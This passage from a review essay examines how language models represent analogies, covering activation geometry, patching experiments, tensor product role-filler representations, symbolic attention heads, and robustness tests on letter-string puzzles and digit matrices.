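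The evidence for Gemma consists of energy and two-dimensional pictures of the activations, with no measurement of parallelism. In late layers, an activation largely reflects the model's prediction of what comes next. Counterparts might therefore move together in those layers simply because the same symbols tend to follow them in this puzzle. Items 1 and 6, for instance, both come before *a* and *b*.

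Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence is correlational and that their task has no measure of the distance between two domains. The invented sets are neither near to nor far from each other, so the results give little evidence about whether the mechanism would work between domains as distant as planets and electrons.

### Water, war and food

Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, compared two distant domains, words for states of water (such as "icy water" and "boiling water") and temperatures in degrees. For each item, they averaged a model's activations over texts that express it and subtracted the average over texts that do not. The texts about water contained no numerical temperatures, and the texts about temperatures contained no words for water.

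Cowley and colleagues then computed the step from each item to each warmer one. Within each domain, they measured how similar every step was to every other step, then checked whether steps that were similar among the water words were also similar among the temperatures. At layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B, the rank correlation was 0.62 for degrees Celsius. When they shuffled the items, the correlation averaged 0.31 and exceeded 0.41 5 percent of the time.

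The two domains therefore have partly matching arrangements. Yet the cosine between a step among the water words and its counterpart among the temperatures averaged only 0.07, which is nearly perpendicular. A made-up example shows how both can be true. Suppose icy, warm and boiling water are at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and 1, 35 and 100 degrees are at (5, 5), (5, 6) and (4, 6). The second triangle is the first after a quarter turn and a shift. The steps within each triangle form the same angles with one another, but each step is perpendicular to its counterpart.

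This alignment differs from the one in the small transformer because adding one fixed vector cannot turn the first triangle into the second. To get a temperature from a description of water, a model would first have to rotate one arrangement onto the other, much as researchers do when they map the representation of "France" from one model to another.

The team also tested the metaphors of argument as war, ideas as food, and importance as size. For example, they paired "attack" with "criticise" and "digest" with "comprehend". The texts used each word only in its literal sense and excluded phrases such as "a half-baked idea". All three metaphors showed matching arrangements, and two models with 32 billion parameters gave similar results. Ideas as food was the weakest, and it lost statistical significance at layer 10 when the researchers removed one pair whose vectors steered the model poorly.

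They had less success with professions. A doctor, patient and clinic play the same roles in medicine as a lawyer, client and law firm do in legal work, but only 2 of 10 pairs of professions matched better than chance. Cowley and colleagues suspect that professions are too similar overall, so other resemblances obscure the roles. Each comparison also had only six roles, which makes a real match harder to detect.

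The result for professions matters because structure-mapping theory is about roles in a system of relations. Temperature and size may be easier cases, because the items in each domain form a scale from low to high. Two scales that bend in similar ways could match whatever they measure. Shuffling the items does not test for this, because it removes the order that makes them a scale. A better control would pair the water words with an unrelated scale, such as stages of life from infancy to old age. Argument and war do not form a simple scale, so their match is better evidence for the third premise.

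### Finding a relation and applying it

None of these measurements shows where a model goes wrong when it fails an analogy. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) investigated this in Llama-2-13B, Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, using questions such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to".

A model may fail such a question because it does not know who wrote *1984*, or answer it correctly only because it associates the title with Orwell. The team therefore kept only questions for which the model could name both authors when asked directly. They discarded questions that the model still answered correctly with "Jane Austen" removed or when given only "*1984* is to". They then sampled 500 right and 500 wrong answers for each model from the remaining questions.

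The researchers then stopped the last token from attending to particular earlier words. Blocking attention to *Persuasion* made little difference, but blocking attention to "Jane Austen" or "1984" in the middle and upper layers noticeably reduced accuracy. By those layers, the model seems to have gathered the information it needs from the first pair at the position of the author's name. In questions that the model got wrong, blocking attention to "as" often changed the answer, so the model may be failing to carry over information from the first pair correctly at that word.

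To see what the activations contained, Lee and colleagues copied them into other prompts and had the model describe them. When the model had answered correctly, they could usually get it to name the relation, such as "author of". When it had answered incorrectly, it named the relation much less often, although it still described the people and works. However, the prompts contained clues to the relation. To decode the activation for Arthur Conan Doyle, the researchers put it after "The Sign of Four is to", so the model could have inferred "author of" from the title and an activation that only identified Doyle.

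Two repairs provide more direct evidence. In failed questions about authors, composers and official languages, the team first replaced the opening pair with a pair from a question the model had answered correctly. If the model still failed, they copied the activation for the new pair's second item, such as "Jane Austen", to the position of "as".

| Share of errors repaired | Llama-2-13B | Gemma-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
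|---|---|---|---|
| By a new first pair | 32.3% | 38.4% | 35.6% |
| By patching, among the errors that remained | 25.9% | 38.1% | 30.5% |
| By either repair | 49.8% | 61.9% | 55.3% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble both finding a relation and applying it, whereas people usually find applying it easy. The patching results suggest that some of the needed information was present but did not reach the right place. But the percentages are for the best pair of layers to copy from and to, chosen from 1,600 pairs in the case of Llama-2-13B, so part of the gain may be luck.

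The first repair has a similar weakness. The team selected these questions because the model had failed them, so almost any change to the wording would turn some failures into successes. Making the same swap in questions the model had answered correctly would show how many successes it turns into failures. The questions also all use the same relation, between a book and its author, which makes them near analogies.

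### Matching stories

Lee and colleagues used StoryAnalogy, a set of 360 multiple-choice questions, to test analogies between situations with little in common on the surface. For example, missing a train but meeting a dear friend matches getting injured but coming back stronger, because in both stories something good follows a misfortune. They gave each model a source story and asked it to choose between an analogous story and a distractor that shares many nouns with the source. They asked each question twice, swapping the order of the options, and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the analogous story both times.

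Independent guesses would get about 90 of the 360 questions right. The chat version of Llama-2-13B got 150, Qwen2.5-14B got 197, and Gemma-2-9B got 219.

Lee and colleagues trained probes to tell pairs of analogous stories from pairs made up of a source story and its distractor. In layers 20 to 30 of the Qwen model, the probes were right 82.9 percent of the time on average. They take this as evidence that the model represents analogical structure. But the distractors share nouns with the source by design, and the analogous stories mostly do not, so a probe could do well by labelling any pair without shared nouns an analogy. The original questions also included two random stories as options, which the team left out. These would have made a good control because they are not analogous to the source and share few nouns with it.

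The mutual alignment score is a better measure. It compares the activation for every token in one story with the activation for every token in the other, and counts the pairs in which each token is the other's closest match. The score is this count divided by the number of tokens in the shorter story. The following table shows invented cosines for two stories, one about water flowing through a pipe into a house and the other about air passing through the windpipe into the lungs.

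| | air | windpipe | lungs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **water** | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| **pipe** | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| **house** | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

"Water" and "air" are each other's closest match, and so are "house" and "lungs", so both pairs count. "Pipe" is closest to "air", but "air" is closer to "water", so "pipe" has no mutual match. Two of the three possible matches count, for a score of 2/3.

When the models answered correctly, the source story scored higher with the analogous story than with the distractor, especially in the middle layers. When they answered incorrectly, the distractor scored higher in most layers. Shared nouns should raise the distractor's score, so they cannot explain the result for correct answers. However, some analogous stories may be closer in meaning to their source, which would both raise the score and make the question easier.

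The score also does not measure the relations between the words. If the labels "air" and "lungs" in the table were swapped, "water" would match "lungs" and "house" would match "air", but the score would still be 2/3. Structural alignment in Gentner's sense requires a one-to-one matching that preserves relations, and the mutual alignment score measures only how far the matching is one-to-one.

### How training could align two concepts

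In *Feature Resemblance*, Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026) study theoretically when training would align two concepts. They define an analogy as inferring, from the properties two things share, that they also share another. Suppose a model learns that chairs and sofas are used for resting and that sofas are furniture. The test is whether it concludes that chairs are furniture too.

For a heavily simplified transformer, they prove that the answer depends on the order of training. The model passes the test if it learns all three kinds of fact together, with enough repetition of the facts about resting, or if it learns both facts about resting before the fact about furniture. If it first learns that chairs are for resting and that sofas are furniture, and only afterwards that sofas are for resting, it fits all the training facts but does no better on the test than guessing.

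The explanation is geometric. The vectors for "chair" and "sofa" start out perpendicular. When the model has to learn the answer "resting" for both, training changes a matrix inside it until that matrix maps both words to almost the same direction. Anything the final layer then learns about that direction applies to both words, so "furniture" transfers from "sofa" to "chair". In the order that fails, the two words have different answers in the first phase, so training does not align them.

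The proof freezes the matrix in the second phase so that only the final layer can change, which makes this failure more likely. But GPT-2, trained without that restriction, behaved the same way, passing 100 percent of the tests in the first two conditions and 0.7 percent in the third.

Larger pretrained models showed a weaker version of this pattern after further training on facts like those about chairs and sofas. Qwen-3-8B passed 84 percent of the tests when it learned everything together, 75 percent when the facts about categories came last, and 34 percent when a fact about shared use came last. The 34 percent score may also be low because the model had just trained on what things are used for and had partly forgotten how to answer questions about what they are.

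The alignment measurements also don't fit the theory neatly. In a Llama model with one billion parameters, learning everything together gave a slightly higher cosine than learning categories last (0.82 against 0.80), but a lower success rate (73 percent against 86 percent). In Qwen-3-8B, the ordinary cosines barely differed across the three conditions. The expected order appeared once the researchers kept only the strongest 20 percent of certain activations.

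Xu and colleagues treat two-step reasoning as a special case of the same process. To get from A to C through B, their model needs training examples that map B to itself, which bring A and B together. GPT-2 succeeded 99.7 percent of the time with such examples and never without them. Minegishi and colleagues' model learned two-step facts earlier and more reliably than it learned counterparts, which seems to conflict with this result, but that model saw 90 percent of the two-step facts during training, whereas GPT-2 saw none.

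The theory explains how a property can spread between things that are already alike. A chair and a sofa, for example, share the attribute of being used for resting. Alignment means that the representations of two concepts point in almost the same direction, so whatever the model learns about one carries over to the other. A model that aligned the sun and the nucleus in this way would also transfer yellowness and heat to the nucleus. To draw an analogy between distant domains, the model would have to keep the two concepts separate and transfer only the relations. Xu and colleagues suggest that their definition covers such cases if each object is an ordered pair, but in their proofs each object is a single token.

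### Alignment without use

A matching arrangement helps a model only if later computation uses it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) found that models can build the right geometry but largely fail to use it. They assigned unrelated words to the squares of a hidden grid and gave open models a long sequence in which each word was a grid neighbour of the one before. As the sequence grew, the activations for the words came to mirror the grid. The researchers measured this with Dirichlet energy divided by the total for all pairs of words, so rescaling the activations would not change the result.

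The prompt then gave examples of a simple rule, such as replacing each word with the word two squares below it, and asked the model to apply the rule to a new word. Accuracy was only about 40 percent even in the more successful conditions, on a four-by-four grid. When the prompt listed the coordinates of every word instead, some models got more than 75 percent right. They could therefore learn the rule, and their activations contained the grid, but they mostly failed to apply the rule to that grid.

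Part of the trouble may be that the words' activations reflected the grid less accurately in the examples of the rule than in the original sequence. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did better when the words lay along a line, but they also did badly on grids. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

Lepori and colleagues show that low energy and a right answer do not always occur together. This weakens any argument that a model uses an alignment just because the alignment is present in Gemma 2 or in pairs of stories. Their result does not show that models ignore alignments learned from text, because these grids are new to the model, while the analogy between the atom and the solar system may have appeared many times in its training data.

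Interventions can answer this question, but the few that exist leave gaps. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) changed sparse autoencoder features linked to relations and checked whether a probe then detected a different relation. Llama 3.1 was the only model in which adding and removing the features both had strong effects, so results from one model may not hold for others. The study also measured the probe's prediction, which may differ from the model's own answer. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a design closer to what the fourth premise requires. It takes the relational structure from one context, adapts it to another with a rotation or reflection, and measures the causal effect.

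Cowley and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown matching arrangements but not that a model uses them. They cite one case in which a model does, a counting task that Gurnee and colleagues studied in 2025. In that task, attention heads align two separate curves in latent space before comparing them. However, both curves represent numbers of characters, so they are much more closely related than planets and electrons.

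## Roles and variables inside the model

An analogy pairs things by the roles they play. Besides stable representations of "sun" and "planet" and a reusable vector for "revolves around", a model may therefore need something like a variable for "the body at the centre", which the sun fills in the solar system and the nucleus fills in the atom.

### The clever spy and the clever poet

The sentences "the spy helped the clever poet" and "the clever spy helped the poet" contain the same words. In the simplest version of the linear representation hypothesis, the activation for a sentence is the sum of the vectors for its concepts. Order doesn't affect a sum, so both sentences get the same one, and a model with only this sum could not determine who was clever. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of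 Artificial Neural Networks* that it arises wherever arrangement matters, since 4 − 7 is not 7 − 4, and "if P, then Q" is not "if Q, then P".

A model could avoid the problem by storing a separate vector for every combination of word and position, such as "clever, describing the object". But it would need an enormous number of vectors, and learning the one for "clever, describing the object" would not help it with "clever, describing the subject".

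Paul Smolensky, one of McCoy's co-authors, proposed a more economical solution in the late 1980s, the tensor product representation. It has one vector for each element, called a filler, and one for each position, called a role. To bind a filler f to a role r, it multiplies every number in f by every number in r. The result, written f ⊗ r, is a grid of numbers, and the grid for a whole structure is the sum of the grids for its parts:

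T = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + ...

Suppose the fillers are sun = (1, 2) and planet = (3, 1), and the roles are (1, 1) for the body at the centre and (1, −1) for the body that revolves. Binding the sun to the centre role gives a grid with rows (1, 1) and (2, 2). Binding the planet to the revolving role gives a grid with rows (3, −3) and (1, −1). The table compares the sum of these two grids with the sum when the planet is at the centre and the sun revolves.

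| | Plain sum of fillers | First row of T | Second row of T |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planet revolves around the sun | (4, 3) | (4, −2) | (3, 1) |
| The sun revolves around the planet | (4, 3) | (4, 2) | (3, −1) |

The plain sums are identical, but the grids differ. Taking the dot product of each row with (0.5, 0.5) recovers the body at the centre, because that vector's dot product is 1 with the centre role and 0 with the revolving role. The result is (1, 2), the sun, for the first grid and (3, 1), the planet, for the second. This is called unbinding, and it is exact as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

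If a model used the same two role vectors for the atom, (0.5, 0.5) would also extract the nucleus from the atom's grid. The model could then match the sun with the nucleus even if their own vectors had nothing in common and there were no constant displacement from each item to its counterpart. Shared roles are therefore another way for the third premise to be true.

Tensor products also produce parallelograms. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) note that replacing one filler with another in the same role always changes the total by the same amount, whatever fills the other roles. They tested this on small networks that had learned to copy or reverse lists of numbers. For example, the encoding of 2 1 7, minus that of 3 1 0, plus that of 3 5 0, should give the encoding of 2 5 7. The nearest encoding was the right one 99.2 percent of the time,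 even though the lists in the question were allowed as answers. Most tests of "king" and "queen" exclude the words in the question. But the account covers "king" and "queen" only if the words have an internal structure, such as "male" in the role of gender.

### Three kinds of attention head

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for variables using a task made of random words, so that associations between the words can't help. Each prompt contains two complete examples of a rule and an unfinished third. Under the rule ABA, the third word repeats the first, so the answer to "dog tree dog, lamp sock lamp, blue run" is "blue". Under ABB, the third word repeats the second. Meta's Llama 3 70B got 95 percent of these problems right.

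The researchers propose that the model solves them in three steps, each carried out by a different kind of attention head:

1. In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* compare the third item of each example with the two before it. They pass on the position of the match and not the word, so "dog" and "lamp" both become "A".
2. In middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* work at the end of the prompt. They collect the variables from the third items and predict that the next variable is also A.
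3. In late layers, *retrieval heads* find the word that stands for A in the unfinished example, and the model outputs "blue".

To test whether a head carries the variable or the word, the researchers compared the ABA prompt above with an ABB prompt, "tree dog dog, sock lamp lamp, run blue". In both prompts, the third items are "dog" and "lamp" and the right answer is "blue", but the third items stand for A in the ABA prompt and B in the ABB prompt. The researchers copied the output of individual heads from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt. If a head carries the word, the answer should stay "blue". If it carries the variable, the model should instead answer "run", the B item in "blue run", which is wrong for both prompts.

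Copying the outputs of a few early heads, the symbol abstraction heads, at the third items shifted the model towards this odd answer. Copying the outputs of some middle-layer heads, the symbolic induction heads, at the end of the prompt did the same. To test for retrieval heads, the team kept the rule but swapped the last two words, so the second prompt ended in "run blue" and its answer was "run". Copying the output of certain late heads carried that answer over. This test is weaker because any component that holds the chosen answer would pass it. However, the heads also attended to the correct word in the unfinished example, which was the first under ABA and the second under ABB.

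The team then switched heads off, starting with those that had the largest effects. For all three kinds, the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. When the team switched off the heads with the smallest effects in the same layers, they had to remove almost all of them to lower the probability as much. This comparison favors the team's conclusion, since heads with no effect on this task may do little in general, but it shows that the model depends on the heads the team identified.

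Yang and colleagues later tested 13 models from four families. They found similar mechanisms in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, but not reliably in GPT-2, which also did poorly on the task. They saw a similar three-stage sequence in letter-string puzzles and verbal analogies, although different tasks may use different attention heads. If they do, the tasks share a method, but a researcher who finds the variable "A" in one task can't assume that it has the same form in another.

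These variables may also be less general than they appear because they may depend on the prompt's format. The symbolic induction heads are largely the same heads that produce function vectors, which depend heavily on format. Across all heads, the scores for symbolic induction and for producing function vectors had a correlation of 0.82. The ABA prompts all had one format, so the experiment leaves open whether the model would still represent "A" in a different one.

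### What makes the heads appear

Nobody designed these heads, so either the transformer's architecture or its training data must lead to them. To find out which, Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB rules. Their standard network had the same design as GPT-2 small, and each prompt contained a complete example and an unfinished one.

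The main measure was the flip rate, the share of ABA prompts on which the network gave the answer for the ABB rule after its activations were changed. To make the change, the researchers averaged the network's activations at the third item over many ABA prompts and over matching ABB prompts. On each new ABA prompt, they subtracted the first average and added the second. A high flip rate means that the network represents the rule the same way whatever the words are, and uses that representation.

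| What Li and Webb varied | Least diverse training | More diverse training |
|---|---|---|
| Number of different prompts | 200: near 0% | 100,000: 100% |
| Size of vocabulary | 50 tokens: 0% | 500 tokens or more: close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 rules: 5% | 10 rules: 95% |
| Share of tokens that only ever play one role | all: near 0% | none: 98% |

The result for 200 prompts is unsurprising, because those networks had memorised their training data and failed on new prompts. In the last row, every token always plays the same role, so a network can learn which tokens are As and which are Bs and ignore the pattern. Networks trained this way scored near the ceiling on new prompts of the same kind with a flip rate near zero, which shows that a network can get the answers right without the variable. When the researchers reversed the roles at test time, networks with a vocabulary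 of only 100 tokens failed, but those with larger vocabularies did not.

With 50 or 100 tokens, the networks first found a solution that relied on token statistics and worked on new prompts. When Li and Webb kept training them long after that, the flip rate rose sharply.

The architecture made little difference. Li and Webb removed three features of the transformer that seem useful for handling symbols, one at a time, and the flip rate stayed at 90 to 100 percent. They then trained a plain network without attention. It reached 100 percent in all five runs but needed about twice as many training steps as the transformer to learn the task. A second task, with prompts such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" and the answer "tall", gave similar results.

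Li and Webb conclude that diverse data drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms, but the flip rate may be an easy test. With three-item rules, "the third item is an A" and "the rule is ABA" are the same information, so a network needs only a two-way switch to pass, and a plain network can certainly learn one. A switch does less than a variable, which other steps could use to look up whatever currently fills it. The same ambiguity affects the symbol abstraction heads in Llama, though the later heads there do seem to perform the lookup.

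The trained transformers also reproduced only part of what Yang and colleagues found. They developed symbol abstraction heads, three of them in an early layer, but no symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads. Instead, they stored the two words of the unfinished example in separate parts of the latent space. Depending on the rule, they then rotated those parts or left them unchanged, so that the right word was where the output step reads it. Li and Webb suspect that models develop the missing heads only when there is a greater variety of rules and more uncertainty about which one applies.

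### Replacing activations with a formula

McCoy and colleagues tested the role-and-filler idea on more demanding material. They gave GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, six kinds of problem: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and turning English sentences into the passive, the present tense or a question. They then tried to reproduce its activations with the formula

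activation ≈ W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + ...) + b

W and b turn the grid into a list of the right length. For each task and each of the model's 25 layers, the team trained the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b so that this list came as close as possible to the real activations.

The formula requires a role for each word, so the team wrote a parsing program for each task to assign them. In the sentence tasks, the program might label "clever" as the adjective that describes the object. The researchers also assumed that the activation for each token contains all the earlier tokens, and that each earlier token's role depends on both its own position and the current token's. "Clever" thus has one role in the activation for the noun it describes and another in the activation for a later verb.

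The test replaced GPT-OSS's activations with the formula's output for every token of the problem and at every layer. Only the instructions and fixed wording kept their original activations. Accuracy barely changed, and the largest loss was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. When the formula gave all words the same role, or put only one word into each activation, the model did worse on all six tasks.

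The best-fitting set of roles was also the largest in five of the six tasks, which gave the formula more numbers to adjust. But in experiments on small networks that manipulate lists of letters, more roles did not always give a better fit. The 21 roles defined by a letter's distance from both ends fitted better every time than the 729 roles defined by its neighbours.

### Moving "clever" to another noun

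A formula that reproduces whole activations might still misdescribe their parts, so McCoy and colleagues edited single parts. They took the model's activations for "the spy helped the clever poet", subtracted the formula's term for "clever" describing the object, and added its term for "clever" describing the subject. If the model combines words with roles in this way, it should continue as if the prompt had been "the clever spy helped the poet".

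The model gave the expected output 90.3 percent of the time on average across 31 kinds of edit. The following edits all changed an element's role.

| Edit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Swap two numbers in a calculation | 97.8% |
| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 95.8% |
| Move a letter from one list to another in a program | 95.0% |
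| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89.2% |

Some of these edits require other changes in the sentence. For example, when a relative clause moves from a singular noun to a plural one, its verb has to change from "recommends" to "recommend", and the model usually made that change too. In a separate check, edits that followed sentence structure worked well, while edits that followed only word order mostly failed.

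The edits also suggest that a word's role is stored partly in the activations of other tokens. To replace one word with another, it was nearly enough to edit the activations for that word alone. When the team moved a word to a new role, success dropped substantially unless they also edited the activations of other tokens. A search for roles at a single token, as in many patching experiments, could therefore easily miss them.

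These results don't yet rule out a separate vector for every combination of word and role, because the formula could have learned each combination individually. So the researchers fitted it again without some combinations, such as the word "scientist" as the subject of a sentence, and tested it on those. If three combinations in a sentence are new, randomly assigning the three leftover words to the three leftover roles will be right one time in six. On sentences with several new combinations, the formula did much better than such guessing. It also did so on every other GPT-OSS task except arithmetic. The model's vectors for words in roles must therefore follow a regular pattern, at least for combinations that are common in its training data.

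That last qualification matters because neural networks often handle new combinations badly. In earlier work by Kim and Linzen, networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it appeared as an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop orderly representations only for the combinations it has encountered. GPT-OSS had already encountered the combinations that were withheld from the formula.

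### Symbols, near-symbols or a good description

Researchers disagree about what such results mean, and the disagreement is older than language models. One side holds that neural networks make symbols unnecessary and that variables are at best a rough summary of what a network does. On the other side, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that a network could think systematically only by implementing a symbol system. In such a system, a variable works the same way whatever fills it, just as x + x = 2x holds for every number.

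McCoy and colleagues take a position between the two, which Smolensky called limitivism, that networks approach symbol systems without quite reaching them. The edits failed about one time in ten, whereas they would never fail in a true symbol system. The researchers also trained a separate network to reconstruct complex sentences from the activation at the closing full stop. It reconstructed 71 percent of the sentences exactly from real activations in a middle layer of GPT-OSS, and 96 percent from the formula's imitations of those activations, although its training included no imitations. The researchers infer that the model contains a noisy version of a structure that the formula states exactly. Alternatively, fitting any simple formula may remove variation that interferes with reconstruction, though that variation could only interfere if the second network relied mainly on the part of the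 activation that the formula captures.

Yang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about Llama. The outputs of the model's symbol abstraction heads were similar mainly when they represented the same variable, but also, to a lesser extent, when they came from the same word. The researchers think this remaining dependence on the word may explain why models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others. Boleda (2025) goes further in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language*, arguing that the two approaches are no longer opposed, because these networks can support both sharp and fuzzy categories.

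A sceptic can reply that the symbols are in the researchers' description, not in the model. McCoy and colleagues chose the roles in advance and wrote the programs that assign them. Critics made a similar complaint about the Structure-Mapping Engine, that its programmers did the hard part. A formula can also fit a network perfectly while containing more than the network does. For example, a formula with a letter's distances from both ends of a list would fit a network that recorded only the distance from the start. Many rival schemes for combining roles with fillers are special cases of this formula, so a good fit does not distinguish between them.

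The edits are good evidence against the strongest form of this scepticism. If the roles existed only in the description, subtracting one and adding another should not make the model move an adjective and correct a verb. The parsing programs are also less of a problem here than for the Structure-Mapping Engine, because GPT-OSS itself works out the structure from plain text, and the programs only help the formula approximate the result. The formula does not explain how the model works out the structure, and McCoy and colleagues do not claim that the model computes tensor products.

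"Symbol" still seems too strong a word, because the team fitted a new formula for each task. The vector for "adjective describing the subject" in the passive task may therefore not resemble the one in the question task, whereas a variable in a computer program is the same whichever part of the program reads it. Comparing the role vectors across tasks, or using those from one task to edit activations in another, would show how close they come to being variables in this sense.

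### From grammatical roles to planets and electrons

The roles in these experiments are much simpler than those in a far analogy. In the ABA task, the only relation is sameness, which an attention head can detect by comparing two tokens directly. To know that a planet revolves around the sun, a model needs facts that the words do not contain. The random words in an ABA prompt also have only one pattern to find, whereas someone who compares the solar system to the atom has to keep the relation of mass and drop that of temperature.

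Sentence roles are limited in a different way, because they depend on the wording. The sun is the subject of "the sun attracts the planet" but the object of a preposition in "the planet revolves around the sun". Its part in the system is the same in both sentences, but a model that tracked only grammatical positions would give it two different roles. The experiment on turning sentences into the passive comes closer to what an analogy needs, since the model has to preserve who helped whom while changing the grammar. But it could do that with a rule for rearranging words.

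An analogy also needs the same role in two domains. Cowley and colleagues got weak results for pairs of professions, but they compared the steps between whole concepts. This comparison could miss a shared role if the role is only a small component, so the results do not settle whether models have such roles.

Role-and-filler edits offer a more direct test. A researcher could fit the formula to sentences about planets, using roles such as "body at the centre" instead of "subject", and vary the grammar so that the central body is not always the subject. The researcher could then use those role vectors to edit the model's activations for sentences about atoms. If the model then described the nucleus as revolving around the electron, it would be using one role for both domains. The model might still describe both systems correctly if the edit worked only for planets, but it would have to match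 the nucleus with the sun in some other way.

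## How well analogy-making holds up on unfamiliar problems

If a model represents a relation abstractly, it should be able to apply it to material it has never seen. Researchers can test this without looking inside the model by giving it analogies with a familiar structure and unfamiliar content. Much of the argument over such tests concerns letter-string puzzles, the kind that Copycat solved.

### Letter strings in a new alphabet

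If *abc* changes to *abd*, most people say *pqr* should change to *pqs*, because they take the rule to be "replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet". Other rules also fit the example. "Replace the last letter with d" gives *pqd*, and "replace every c with d" leaves *pqr* unchanged. No answer is strictly correct, so researchers score the one they consider most abstract as right.

A solver needs to know almost nothing except the order of the alphabet. But a language model has met that order countless times in training, and it may have met the puzzles too, since some web pages discuss them. Researchers therefore shuffle the alphabet and print the new order above the problem. One shuffled alphabet begins

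x y l k w b f z t n j r q

Suppose *xylk* changes to *xylw*. In this alphabet w comes right after k, so the last letter has moved forward by one, as it does when *abc* changes to *abd*. Only the order of the letters is new. The letter after r is q, so *tnjr* changes to *tnjq*. A solver who mistakenly uses the ordinary alphabet will answer *tnjs*.

### GPT-3 against students

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave GPT-3 and 57 university students letter-string problems in the ordinary alphabet. In the harder problems, the target differed from the source in more ways. For example, if *abcd* changes to *abce*, then *iijjkkll* should change to *iijjkkmm*, and *ixjxkxlx* to *ixjxkxmx*. Some problems had letters in the source and words in the target, so "cold cool warm" should become "cold cool hot".

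GPT-3 did better than the average student. Its odds of a right answer were 1.76 times as high, so on a problem that half the students solved, it would have had about a 64 percent chance of being right. It also tended to be less accurate on the same kinds of problem as the students, with a correlation of 0.7 between their accuracies across 41 kinds.

The team also invented a test called digit matrices, a text version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, which psychologists use to measure reasoning. Each problem is a three-by-three grid with the last cell empty. If the rows are 2 3 4, then 3 4 5, then 4 5 and a blank, the answer is 6. GPT-3 beat 40 students on these problems, and it could not have memorised them, because nobody had published any before.

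However, the text version makes part of the task easier. In Raven's pictures, a solver must first separate shape, colour and size, whereas the text already gives each its own digit. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter had made the same complaint about the descriptions that programmers write for the Structure-Mapping Engine. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) says only that the conversion "arguably" preserves the demands of the original. One point in the text version's favour is that people made errors at very similar rates on both versions.

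GPT-3 was weakest on far analogies between stories, where its choices were not reliably better than guessing. Each of these problems has a source story and two candidates that share its events, but only one has the same causal relations between those events. Students clearly did better, and 15 of the 54 made no mistakes. GPT-4 also did better than GPT-3 in a preliminary test.

Webb and colleagues also tested GPT-3 on a famous problem in which a doctor must destroy a tumour with rays that would harm healthy tissue at full strength. GPT-3 first suggested injecting a source of radiation into the tumour. After reading a story about a general who splits up his army to attack a fortress from several sides, it proposed aiming several weak rays at the tumour. When the researchers added two irrelevant stories, it went back to the injection until they told it to consider the earlier stories. People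 behave in much the same way. GPT-3's training data probably included the solution, but the model produced it only when the prompt drew attention to the parallel.

### Altered alphabets, matrices and stories

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that GPT-3's scores might come from similar problems in its training data. They used the shuffled alphabet above and also doubled the step, so that *xylk* changed to *xylb*. GPT-3 got fewer than 10 percent right on four of the six problem types, while 121 students did about as well as on the originals. GPT-3 held up only when it had to remove a repeated letter or sort the letters, and those answers use only letters already in the string.

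The main test changed both the alphabet and the step, so it can't show which change lowered GPT-3's accuracy. Hodel and West also tested GPT-3 with only the alphabet changed, to check that it understood the task. But they counted 30 percent of its original accuracy as enough to show understanding, and GPT-3 fell below that threshold on problems about the previous letter.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger and better-controlled test. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters to new places in the alphabet, kept the step at one letter in the basic problems, and also made alphabets from symbols. They compared GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 263 people recruited online.

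On the basic problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models were less accurate with unfamiliar ones, especially those made of symbols. Averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75 percent right, GPT-3 49 percent and GPT-4 45 percent. On harder problems, where the target differed from the source in three further ways, people got only 26 percent right and GPT-4 got 20 percent, and the alphabet made little difference to either. People's advantage in handling unfamiliar alphabets therefore appears mainly on easy problems.

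For the digit matrices, Lewis and Mitchell moved the blank to a random cell or replaced the digits with symbols.

| Digit matrices answered correctly | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.5% | 81.3% | 81.0% |
| Blank in a random cell | 77.1% | 48.0% | 47.7% |
| Symbols instead of digits | 70.4% | 79.0% | 79.2% |

GPT-4 could always locate the blank when asked, so it had not misread the format. Moving the blank from the last cell may have hurt its performance so much because GPT-4 learned to predict the next token, and when the blank is last, the answer is the next thing in the text.

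The row for symbols is evidence in the models' favour. Lewis and Mitchell left out the rules that count up or down, because symbols have no natural order. The remaining rules depend on which items are the same, and the models applied them to symbols as accurately as to digits. Llama's symbol abstraction heads also rely on sameness. To work out which item comes "next", a model must also know the order of the items, and the models failed mainly when that order changed.

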